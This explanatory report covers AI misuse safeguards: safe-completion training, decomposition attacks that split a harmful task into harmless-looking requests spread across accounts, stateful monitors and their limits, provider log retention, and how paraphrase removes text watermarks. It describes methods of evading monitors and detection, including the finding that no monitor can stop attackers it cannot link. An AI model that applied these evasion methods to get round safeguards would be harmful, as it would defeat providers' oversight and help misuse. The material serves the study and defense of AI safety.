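A model trained for safe completion deliberately gives partial answers to some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The model gives a full answer if the request is harmless, general guidance without operational detail if the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives if no part of the request is safe to fulfil. For example, it can give a broad overview of well-known methods to someone who asks how car thieves work, but it should refuse even that if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

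OpenAI's older approach relied heavily on guessing the user's purpose. Yuan and colleagues show the earlier model o3 fully answering one question about igniting pyrotechnics but flatly refusing a more sinister-sounding request for the same information. Their new policy instead restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier.

During training, one score between 0 and 1 rates how helpful an answer is and another rates how safe it is, and the reward is their product:

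reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and so earns a reward of 0. A curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earns 0.1. A general answer scores 0.6 and 1 and earns 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. Helpfulness includes pointing the user towards something safer, so a good refusal can also earn a fair reward.

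Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one for safe completion and one for refusal. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest ties. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. In a comparison of released models on these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's policy-breaking answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, and a language model did the grading.

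OpenAI has kept the approach. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals, although the overview gives no figures for either. OpenAI has also trained Astra to be stricter with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people can send the same request and get different amounts of detail.

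### The same task with different intentions

Tests of safe completion usually compare harmless prompts with unrelated harmful ones, which may also differ in subject or difficulty. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 115 matched sets with the help of language models. Each set contains benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of one task, all equally specific and complex, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. A good model should help fully with the benign version, help only partly with the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one.

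Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, with unsafe answers getting 0. The average was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. A perfect score isn't realistic, because there is often little safe help to give with a malicious request. But much of the shortfall came from ambiguous requests, where safe completion should be most useful. These requests came in sets of five wordings, and on average the models answered all five safely in only 53% of sets. In 21% every answer was unsafe, and in the remaining quarter safety varied with minor changes in wording.

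When models gave only general information in response to the ambiguous request, the grader judged the answer unsafe 58% of the time. The figure was 19% when they first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task.

The example of the student with the essay on the French Revolution shows why this might happen. Suppose the writing assistant declines to write the essay but explains in general terms how bread prices and the royal debt combined to bring down the monarchy. She can't hand in that explanation, but it gives her the argument she needs to structure the essay, which may be the part she lacked. If the assistant instead offers to comment on an outline she writes herself, its help is more specific, but it does less of the forbidden task.

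General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, at 58% compared with 52%, but this doesn't show that they are more dangerous, because each model chose how to respond and presumably answered directly when the request looked mild. A fair comparison would make the models give each kind of answer to the same requests. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also least reliable on the ambiguous requests. Its harm ratings there differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a typical human annotator and about 0.2 for the grader on the other two versions.

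Uppaal and colleagues also took the ambiguous requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models recommended an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recommended withholding something, although it had failed to do so in its own answers, so recognizing that something should be withheld is evidently easier than writing a useful answer without it.

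In the OpenSafeIntent tests, models were less consistently safe on requests for explanation and troubleshooting than on requests for plans and procedures. This poses a difficulty for OpenAI's biology threat model, which assumes that an attacker would need a great deal of troubleshooting. However, each test is a single exchange, while OpenAI's argument concerns help over many steps.

OpenSafeIntent measures whether models respond properly to the intentions users express. It can't measure protection against users who hide their intentions and send the matched benign request instead.

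### Who fills the gap

Safe completion protects people only if the part the model leaves out is hard to supply, and no published study appears to have measured how easily a person can supply it. The reviewers in OpenAI's experiment rated answers for safety and helpfulness but didn't try to use them, and OpenSafeIntent relies on a model's estimate of harm. Rating a general answer as safe therefore involves guessing what a reader could do next.

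A simple experiment could test how much protection partial answers provide. Researchers could set a demanding but harmless task and give one group full answers, a second group answers with the operational detail removed (safe completion), and a third group only the internet, then compare how many people in each group finish. If the second group did nearly as well as the first, removing the detail would protect very little. If it did no better than the third, safe completion would work about as well as a refusal and be much more pleasant to use.

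The nearest existing evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, whose weak model scored about 50% on the biology questions even though GPT-5 refused over half of the pieces. Some of the answers GPT-5 did give may also have been partial, because it had been through safe-completion training. Missing material therefore doesn't necessarily prevent success. But the weak model could choose from the four options printed with each question, and a person following a procedure with a missing step has no such list.

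### Tasks that come apart easily

DecompBench's designers wrote every task to divide into harmless-looking steps. This is reasonable for a stress test, but the results don't show what share of real harmful tasks would divide so neatly. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark whose tasks other researchers had taken from existing collections and then divided. There, division raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 33% to 49% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 45%, whereas on DecompBench both rose from zero to 68%. The increase was smaller on MT-AgentRisk partly because the agents refused only about half of its whole tasks, which left less protection to lose. They also refused its divided tasks more often than DecompBench's, in 20% to 24% of cases, so the pieces seem to have kept more of the original harm.

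In both DecompBench and the biology experiment, a program started with the harmful task written out in full. The program that divided the office tasks also had a description of the company's systems. An outsider would have to discover much of this and might not know which questions to ask. Nobody had to combine the pieces of office work, because each one changed the same simulated systems and the harm accumulated there. The simulation also had no colleagues who might notice a strange entry in the accounts.

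Jones and colleagues concentrated on automated misuse for a related reason. A person who can do the harmful task alone gains nothing new from combining models, except perhaps speed. Recombination matters most for people who can almost do the task. Brown and colleagues call a weak model an imperfect substitute for a non-expert, and it may represent these people poorly.

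## Tests and proofs about monitors that remember earlier requests

In DecompBench, the guard models judged each piece of a task alone. A *stateful monitor* judges a request together with earlier ones, so it is the natural defense against recombination. If the school's writing assistant had such a monitor, the monitor could judge a student's question about the royal debt together with the same student's earlier question about bread prices.

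The school would need *linkage*, a way to tell that both requests came from the same student. It would have to keep the first request until the second arrived, perhaps weeks later. The monitor would also have to flag almost no one else, which is difficult here because the classmate revising for an exam made the same two requests. A record of someone's requests is useful evidence only if harmless users seldom make the same combination of requests.

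### All the pieces in one conversation

When every piece arrives in one conversation, a monitor doesn't have to link requests across conversations. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent works with a user and software tools. In some, the user leads the agent to a harmful goal through a series of harmless-looking requests, typically seven. The researchers tried 17 monitor configurations, most of them ordinary language models told to rate how suspicious each step is from 1 to 10.

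Google's open model Gemma 4, used as the monitor, scored an area under the curve of 0.90 on the divided tasks when it read only the agent's latest message, and 0.95 when it read the whole conversation before judging that message. At a threshold that flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts, it caught 78% of the harmful ones with only the latest message and 94% with the whole conversation. The monitor probably did so well without memory because it was judging the agent's actions, and an agent working on a divided theft eventually has to take a step that looks bad by itself, such as emailing the stolen data to someone.

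A limit of 10% is very loose for a public service, since it allows 100,000 wrong flags for every million harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues also found that the flags often came at the wrong moment. In each harmful transcript, they marked the window from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carried out the overall goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions put their first flag inside this window in only 33% to 50% of the harmful transcripts. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data.

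Nearly all the misses were flags raised too early. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but these often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm and that honest users also take. In another set of transcripts, the agent refused as soon as the conversation turned harmful, yet most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts when judging the agent's actions. A provider may well want to know about a user whose harmful request the agent declined, but if each flag interrupts the conversation or sends it to a reviewer, much of that effort prevents no harm.

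A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, so the transcripts are probably more uniform than real ones. They also link related requests perfectly for the monitor, which a provider can do only while the user stays in one conversation.

### One user over many sessions

Brown and colleagues, whose weak model collected GPT-5's answers to biology questions, also tested whether a monitor could detect this. They first gave Llama-Guard-3-8B, a freely available guard model, one request at a time. The harmful requests were pieces of the same biology questions. The harmless ones were pieces of questions that leading models nearly always answer, taken from WMDP, a published test of hazardous knowledge. This is a demanding test because both kinds of request cover similar subjects.

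The guard scored 0.60 on the pieces, only a little better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the prompts from the same experiment. Its score on the pieces rose to 0.76, but a provider would seldom have training data that matched the attacks so closely.

For the version with memory, they simulated users with between 10 and 400 requests each. The trained guard scored every request, and the system kept each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30. A second model then read these together and labelled the user harmful or harmless. When the trained guard also did this second job, its score rose from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama-3-70B, a larger model without the special training, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model may have gained more because finding a common purpose in a list of requests is harder than judging one request. Both models are old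 as of late 2026, and current ones might gain more.

Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the latest, because a list of recent requests soon fills up with harmless ones. Even so, the false positive rate rose considerably when harmful requests were only a small share of what a user sent.

Because harmful users are rare, a monitor with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 can still flag far more harmless users than harmful ones. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are harmful, and the provider is willing to flag 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 harmless users. How many of the 100 harmful users it catches depends on the shape of the ROC curve. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor would catch about 21 with an area of 0.86 and about 9 with an area of 0.76.

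With the better monitor, about one flagged user in 480 would then be harmful. This is 21 times better than choosing users at random, so the flags could help a provider decide whom to investigate. But the provider could hardly ban people on that evidence, and spending ten minutes checking each flagged user would take nearly 1,700 hours. The calculation also assumes that each person has one account and that the provider can trace every request to it.

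### Patterns across accounts

A person with several accounts, or several people working together, can spread an attack across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a monitor that reads one conversation at a time catches such attacks. In its hacking exercises, a weak model directed agents that ran on a stronger one. The monitor caught essentially every attempt at a modest false positive rate when all the steps took place in one conversation, but only about 20% when the steps were spread over separate accounts.

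Their own monitor compares requests from all accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds it to the nearest cluster of similar requests, whoever sent them. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its cluster contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews the cluster's most suspicious requests together to check whether they belong to one campaign. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

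The researchers mixed the hacking campaigns into ordinary programming and web-browsing conversations:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

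With memory, the monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the campaigns in the harder setting, and caught them about 30% earlier. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor denied any one of its requests, so the attacker may already have had some of the answers by then. False positives are the bigger obstacle. At a false positive rate of 1.47% and 100 harmless conversations to each harmful one, the monitor would refuse about three harmless conversations for every two harmful ones it receives. A real service presumably has a much higher ratio of harmless to harmful traffic, and the monitor would refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

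Six people with full access to the monitor's workings spent two months trying to defeat it, and the researchers used what they learned to improve it. Although they had designed it for divided tasks, it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people tend to try variants of the same prompt from one account. Repeated attempts therefore give a monitor with memory more evidence, while a filter without memory assesses each attempt alone.

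*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which uses no account information. One model learns to place requests that serve the same harmful purpose close together, even when they concern different subjects. A second model, not trained for this task, acts as a check to keep the system from mistaking harmless users with a common interest for conspirators. The system recognised over 76% of harmful purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That false positive rate is several times lower than in the hacking experiment, although the two tests differ in their data and in what was counted. The same three language models divided the tasks for both training and testing, which probably made the harmful requests easier to recognise than requests from an unfamiliar source would be.

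### Who receives the answers

Both of these systems look for requests that seem to belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by Bowen Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, examines what happens when the service can't observe anything that shows which requests belong together. It distinguishes between a *linkable group*, a set of requests that the service can connect through an account or other data, and an *access coalition*, a party that receives a set of answers and can combine them. The two don't always match, since a student with separate school and home accounts is one coalition in two groups, and a family that shares an account is one group that may contain several coalitions.

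Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or their owners may pass all three answers to one person. The service receives the same requests at the same times in both cases, so its monitor can't tell the two cases apart. Reading the answers or the model's internal activity doesn't help, because these are also the same in both cases.

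Sun and colleagues analyse an ideal monitor to find the best that any monitor could do. It has the full history of requests, unlimited computing power, and exact information about which linkable group each request belongs to and which piece it supplies. It lacks only information about who pools the answers. The attacker makes one attempt at each piece, and nothing visible to the service distinguishes that attempt from the matched benign requests for the same piece.

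The monitor can stop a task by blocking just one of its pieces. But because it can't pick out the attacker's request, it has to block every request for that piece to be sure of stopping the attacker. The cheapest piece to block is therefore the one that the fewest harmless users want. Let *D* be the number of matched benign requests for each task's cheapest piece, added up over all the tasks. Let *B* be the number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks, on average, during one attack. The lowest success rate to which any monitor can hold the attacker is then

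success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

This is the success rate on the least protected task, because the attacker can choose which task to attempt. If the monitor blocks no matched benign requests, the attacker always succeeds. If it can block *D* of them, the attacker always fails. Between these extremes, the best monitor in effect tosses a weighted coin at the start of each attack to decide whether to block, for every task, the piece that requires blocking the fewest benign requests.

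The paper applies the formula to 91 programming tasks with 365 pieces in all. In the simplest version, each piece has one matched benign request. To stop every task, the monitor must block one piece of each, which also means denying one benign request per task. *D* is therefore 91, or about 25% of the 365 matched benign requests. Halving the attacker's success rate takes half as many denials, about 12.5%. If a provider will deny only 1% of the benign requests, *B* is 3.65 and the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time.

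These percentages apply only to harmless users who ask for one of the listed pieces. If such requests make up 1% of harmless traffic and the monitor blocks nothing else, denying a quarter of them blocks 0.25% of harmless traffic. A provider might accept that rate, but the refusals would fall repeatedly on programmers who need that sort of code.

The limit is also less severe when a task includes a piece that few harmless users want, because *D* is then smaller and each denial gives more protection. This may apply to biology, where the pieces are often recognisable as parts of something dangerous.

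### When groups give the attacker away

The formula assumes that the attacker's requests come from the same sorts of accounts as everyone else's, but harmless users are often more regular. A software company, for example, may ask for the same kind of code every week from the same account, while an attacker uses a new one.

Sun and colleagues replayed 11,393 matched benign requests for the 365 pieces under several such arrangements. In the most favourable one, the harmless requests for each piece came from one stable, recognisable group and the attacker's requests came from a new group. The monitor could block the first request from each new group for one necessary piece of each task and allow later ones. This stopped every task and denied only about 0.80% of the matched benign requests, because each stable group lost only its first request. When harmless users also arrived in new groups,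 the same protection denied 17.54% of the benign requests. Random arrangements between these two usually gave weak protection. With denials limited to 1%, the attacker's median success rate was 80%.

Repeated attempts remove the advantage, because at any fixed low rate of wrongful denials, the attacker's success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, even against the ideal monitor.

A monitor with a record of who pooled the answers would do far better. It could let each person collect pieces, blocking only the one that would complete a harmful task. In the paper's experiments, this stopped every harmful task and denied no harmless request. That result depends partly on the design, in which no harmless user collects all the pieces of a task. The classmate who asks for both paragraphs would collect them all, so even a monitor with a complete record of her requests would have to either block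 her or let the essay-writer through.

The researchers also tested nine practical or specially assisted monitors, including TwinGate and a version of the clustering monitor. They allowed each to deny at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On the main test tasks, the attacker's success rate was 97.6% against the best monitor that stayed within both limits. TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked nothing at their chosen settings. One monitor had exact information about which piece each request supplied. It could stop every task, but only by denying 22% of the matched benign requests.

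Failure to recognise the pieces explains little of this. Five of the eight scoring methods could tell them from ordinary requests almost perfectly, with areas under the curve of 0.97 to 0.99. Several also seemed able to tell the attacker's requests from the matched benign ones, but the benign ones all began with the same stock phrase. Once the researchers deleted it, every method scored between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. TwinGate's much better results in its own tests came from traffic in which most harmless users' requests were unrelated to the attacker's.

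The experiment supports the mathematics, but it can't show how close real traffic comes to the worst case. Language models wrote the matched benign requests, and the experiment includes only the 91 tasks with at least ten such requests for every piece. Public data don't show how often people pool answers across accounts, or how many harmless users need the pieces of a given harmful task. A provider might also have evidence from outside the conversation, such as payment details or identity checks, that links accounts the paper treats as unconnected.

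### What providers keep and who can read it

Anthropic and OpenAI have both decided that they need to examine more than one request at a time to detect serious misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models that the company considers risky enough to need safeguards that examine stored usage over a period of time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for these models for 30 days. This mainly affected business customers with *zero data retention*, where the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them, because Anthropic was already storing ordinary subscribers' conversations.

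According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and the company records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires it to keep the data longer. These rules limit who reads the data, but a company that has promised its own clients confidentiality may still be unable to let a supplier hold their records.

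Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers in regulated industries had this difficulty. Under the scheme Anthropic announced in September, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. The customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to find people to deal with the alerts.

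Sending the flags to the customer makes sense if a thief is using a bank's account, because the bank knows its own staff and wants to stop the thief. It protects less well when the customer is the one doing harm. Customers also don't benefit equally. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention policy still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers.

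OpenAI took a similar approach a few weeks earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't see the conversations unless the customer shares them. OpenAI therefore keeps more power to intervene than Anthropic describes for itself, but it would have to act on very little information.

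OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. In its developer documentation, it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It may then store their conversations in encrypted form without human review. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead store and read the conversations its classifiers flag.

All these arrangements restrict what people at the provider can read, but software still has to read the conversations, wherever the customer stores them. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users, and consider its false positives both an ethical and a technical question. For example, a wrong flag may lead an employer to examine an employee's private questions about an illness. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so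 customers can't compare the harm from wrong flags with the protection they get.

Storing records separately for each customer may also weaken linkage. Only software that can compare two customers' records can detect a pattern that spans both, and neither announcement explains how that would work. One provider's records also can't show what a person obtained from another provider. In a threat report that includes the case of a Chinese influence operator, OpenAI warns that such people may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If one of those models is a free download running on the person's own computer, no provider has a record of that stage.

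## How much of a text watermark survives rewriting

Monitors rely on the provider's records, which end when the user copies an answer into another document. A watermark stays in the copied text, so anyone with the key can test a finished essay for it without seeing the conversation. But rewriting the essay replaces some of the words that carry the watermark, so protection depends on how much of the watermark remains and how much text there is to test.

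### A secret rule and a count

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues studied a watermark that alters these scores. Many later studies use this watermark as a baseline. A secret rule combines a key with the preceding token to select part of the vocabulary, seemingly at random. The software then raises the scores of these *green* tokens, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.

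Anyone with the key can work out from the text alone which tokens were green at each step and count how many of them the text contains. The detector then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of those that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. A writer who doesn't know the rule will use about γT green tokens by chance, so the numerator is the excess over that number. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. Only about three unmarked texts in 100,000 reach a z of 4.

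Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.25) and the watermark raises the share of green words in the text to a half. A 48-word passage would contain 12 green words on average by chance, but the watermarked passage contains 24. The standard deviation is √(48 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 3, so z = (24 − 12) / 3 = 4.

If someone rewrites the passage and 30% of the excess survives, the share of green words falls from 50% to 32.5%, and 48 words give a z of only 1.2. The detector then needs about 530 words to reach a z of 4. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, but chance variation grows only with the square root of the length, so the required length is inversely proportional to the square of the fraction that survives. The detector needs four times as many words if half the excess survives, and a hundred times as many, or 4,800, if a tenth survives.

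At these lengths z is 4 on average, so about half of the watermarked texts would fall below the detection threshold. Catching 95% of them at the same threshold takes about 105 words before rewriting and about 1,100 after.

Some of the watermark usually survives rewriting because people keep phrases from the original. In the simplest version, each token is checked against the one before it, so every neighbouring pair left intact still counts, while changing one token disturbs both its own check and the next token's. Rules that depend on several preceding tokens are harder for an outsider to work out, but a single change can disturb more checks.

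### Fourteen writers with a reason to remove the mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students in computer science to rewrite watermarked passages until the watermark was no longer detectable, while keeping the meaning and length. The students had about ten minutes for each passage and could not use AI tools. The three most successful would each receive a $100 gift card. The students weakened the watermark more than either of two machine paraphrasers, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 100,000.

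The detector needed only about 250 tokens to catch two of the students, whose rewriting had hardly affected the watermark. It never caught one other student, who paraphrased well and handed in too little text.

Reaching the average of 800 tokens took two or more answers, because the model's answers were 200 to 300 words long and the detector combined the evidence from all the passages a student had rewritten. A teacher with only one rewritten answer would therefore usually have too little text for the detector.

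The original watermark was also unusually strong. The researchers gave green tokens twice the bonus used in most of their other experiments, and selected passages with a z above 9. Strengthening a watermark this much makes the text worse. In a separate comparison, raters preferred an unmarked answer to one with such a watermark 62% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the watermark the students left. In a passage of 300 tokens, a z of 9 means that about 47% of the tokens are green. At 800 tokens, about 31.5% must be green to reach the detection threshold, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so about 30% of the excess over chance survived, or less where the original watermark was stronger. If a fainter watermark lost the same proportion, the detector would need much more text.

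### Short texts and mixed documents

A short watermarked text can be hard to identify even before anyone edits it. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, measured this with OpenMark, a watermark that they train into a model's weights so that it also works in models people download and run themselves. They set a separate threshold for each text length so that the detector flagged about 1% of human texts. It caught all the marked texts of 200 tokens, 93.5% of those of 100 tokens, 71.5% at 50 and 30% at 25. Each length needs its own threshold because chance affects short texts more. The 200-token threshold wrongly flagged 22% of human texts of 25 tokens.

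The watermark also depends on the model having some freedom in its choice of words. When Kirchenbauer's group watermarked short answers to quiz questions, the average z was between about 0.5 and 1.3, far too low to identify the text as watermarked. Computer code carried a weaker mark than ordinary prose because its syntax leaves the model fewer choices.

Combining the output with other text dilutes whatever watermark is left. Say the student who asked for paragraphs on bread prices and the royal debt gets 240 words, with the watermark from the worked example, and uses them in a 1,000-word essay. If she pastes them in unchanged, z for the whole essay is about 4.4, just enough for a flag. If she rewrites them and 30% of the excess survives, z is 1.3, which is unremarkable.

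A detector can instead search for the stretch of text with the highest z. If the two paragraphs are adjacent, the search would find a z of about 8.9 before rewriting but only about 2.7 afterwards. It would also need a higher threshold, because testing many stretches makes a high z more likely by chance. Pooling essays helps more. Ten such rewritten essays by the same student, tested as one text, would have a z of about 4.2. The school would need to keep her essays and know that they were all hers, much as a monitor must link requests to judge them together.

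### Newer watermarks and machine paraphrase

Google has deployed a text watermark called SynthID-Text, and OpenAI has internally implemented one designed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the published tests discussed here, researchers ran their own versions of these designs on open models. Those versions may differ from the companies' systems in watermark strength and detection threshold.

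*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compared ten watermarks, including SynthID-Text. Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark with Kirchenbauer's design, which they also trained into the model's weights. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. The ranges cover a lighter and a heavier paraphrase.

| Watermark | Tested by | Unedited | After one machine paraphrase |
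|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed green list | Liang and colleagues | 99% | 88–98% |
| Kirchenbauer's design | Liang and colleagues | 99% | 49–67% |
| SynthID-Text | Liang and colleagues | 99.8% | 50–65% |
| OpenMark | Xue and colleagues | 92% | 32% |
| Kirchenbauer's design, trained into the weights | Xue and colleagues | 83% | 25% |

After three rounds of paraphrase, detection fell to 17% for OpenMark and 12% for the trained-in version of Kirchenbauer's design. Part of the gap between the two studies probably arises because Xue's group used texts of only 200 tokens and because a watermark that a model has to learn is weaker to begin with. People who download a model can also weaken such a watermark without editing the text, by training the model further. Further training on unrelated mathematics reduced detection of OpenMark from 92% to between 17% and 43%.

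The fixed green list did best in Liang's tests because changing a word doesn't alter the list for the words around it. But in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a single paraphrase removed the mark from every text in which the detector had originally found it, both with a fixed list and with Kirchenbauer's design. Such different results for the same design suggest that the choice of texts, paraphraser and threshold matters as much as the watermark.

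SynthID-Text did almost as badly in the same study, where 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found the mark lost it after editing. But that detector had found the mark in only 20% of marked texts before any editing, compared with 99.8% in Liang's tests, so the result probably reflects a badly tuned detector more than Google's watermark. Liang's figures are a better guide, and in those tests translation reduced detection of SynthID-Text to 23%.

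A newer design fared no better than these. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark tied to the way some models route each token through a few of their many sub-networks. Paraphrasing the text once reduced detection to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, with false positives at about 1%. The paraphrases stayed much closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt did, so the loss didn't come from replacing the content.

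Some designers tie the secret rule to the meaning of the text instead, since meaning should survive a change of words. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) lists several attempts. In Liang's tests, paraphrasing cut detection of one of them from 98% to between 30% and 40%, a worse result than for Kirchenbauer's design. *SAMark* (2026) adds that rewriting a paragraph can reorder its sentences, which disrupts the signal throughout if the marks are attached to whole sentences.

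A school may also need a false positive rate much lower than 1%. Xue and colleagues found that lowering the rate to 0.1% reduced detection of unedited OpenMark text from 92% to 78%. Detection of paraphrased text would presumably fall below the 32% in the table.

### Light edits and better detectors

Most people who edit a model's answer aren't trying to hide anything, and may change only a few words. In *ByteMark* (2026), randomly deleting or inserting about 15% of the words left the area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for both SynthID-Text and Kirchenbauer's design. But *ByteMark* also warns that detection at a fixed threshold can be poor even when this area is high.

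*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss can depend heavily on which words are replaced. In tests on 400-token texts carrying Aaronson's watermark, with a false positive rate of 1%, replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced detection from 87.8% to 64.7%. When the replaced tokens were the 5% with the strongest signal, detection fell to 30.2%. The edits were simulated, and the small, old model's settings left it little freedom in choosing words, which made the watermark weak from the start, so a stronger watermark would lose less.

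Watermarks that carry a message, such as an account number that would let the provider trace a text to a user, are even more fragile. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), almost no 32-bit messages survived intact once edits reached 10% of the words. After a paraphrase, the detector read individual bits barely more accurately than it would have by guessing. Messages are harder to recover because nearly all of their parts must be right for them to be useful, whereas a detector that only checks whether a watermark is present can add up weak evidence from the whole text.

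A better detector can recover some of the loss without changing the watermark. Liang's group tested one that gives more weight to tokens that had plausible alternatives. With Kirchenbauer's design, it raised detection from 49% to 57% after the heavier paraphrase and from 22% to 46% after translation.

Li and colleagues worked out how far such improvements can go for Aaronson's watermark. In their analysis, a text has n tokens, a share of about n⁻ᵖ still carries the mark, and the model's freedom at each step is about n⁻ᑫ. As texts grow longer, the best possible test can become almost free of errors if q + 2p is less than 1, but no test can if it is more than 1. When q is close to zero, p can be almost a half, so the mark can still be detected when the surviving share shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The text length needed therefore grows roughly as the inverse square of the surviving share,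 as in the worked example.

Detectors that add up a score for each token need q + p to be less than a half, a stricter condition than the best test's when the model has little freedom. With q at 0.25 and a text of 10,000 tokens, the smallest detectable share is about 10% for these detectors and about 3% for the best test, ignoring constant factors. Li and colleagues also give a practical test that reaches the better limit without knowing how much of the text has been edited. Better tests therefore help most when the text is long and the watermark is faint, and can do little for a short rewritten answer.

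### Why a watermark can be both provably robust and provably removable

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A *weak* watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker can do two things. The first is to judge whether one answer to a prompt is as good as another. The second is to make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and, when repeated many times, can turn one good answer into practically any other good answer.

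The proof assumes that the detector must have a low false positive rate. To rarely flag unmarked writing, it can treat only a small share of the good answers to a prompt as marked. Someone who moves from one good answer to another for long enough will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one, whatever the secret rule is. The final answer must be as good as the first but can make different points, so an essay on the French Revolution could become a quite different essay that would get the same grade.

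Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks, and the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. A language model that compared the results with the originals rated them slightly worse on average, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this average covers only the successful attempts. The theorem also applies beyond text, and the same approach removed two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

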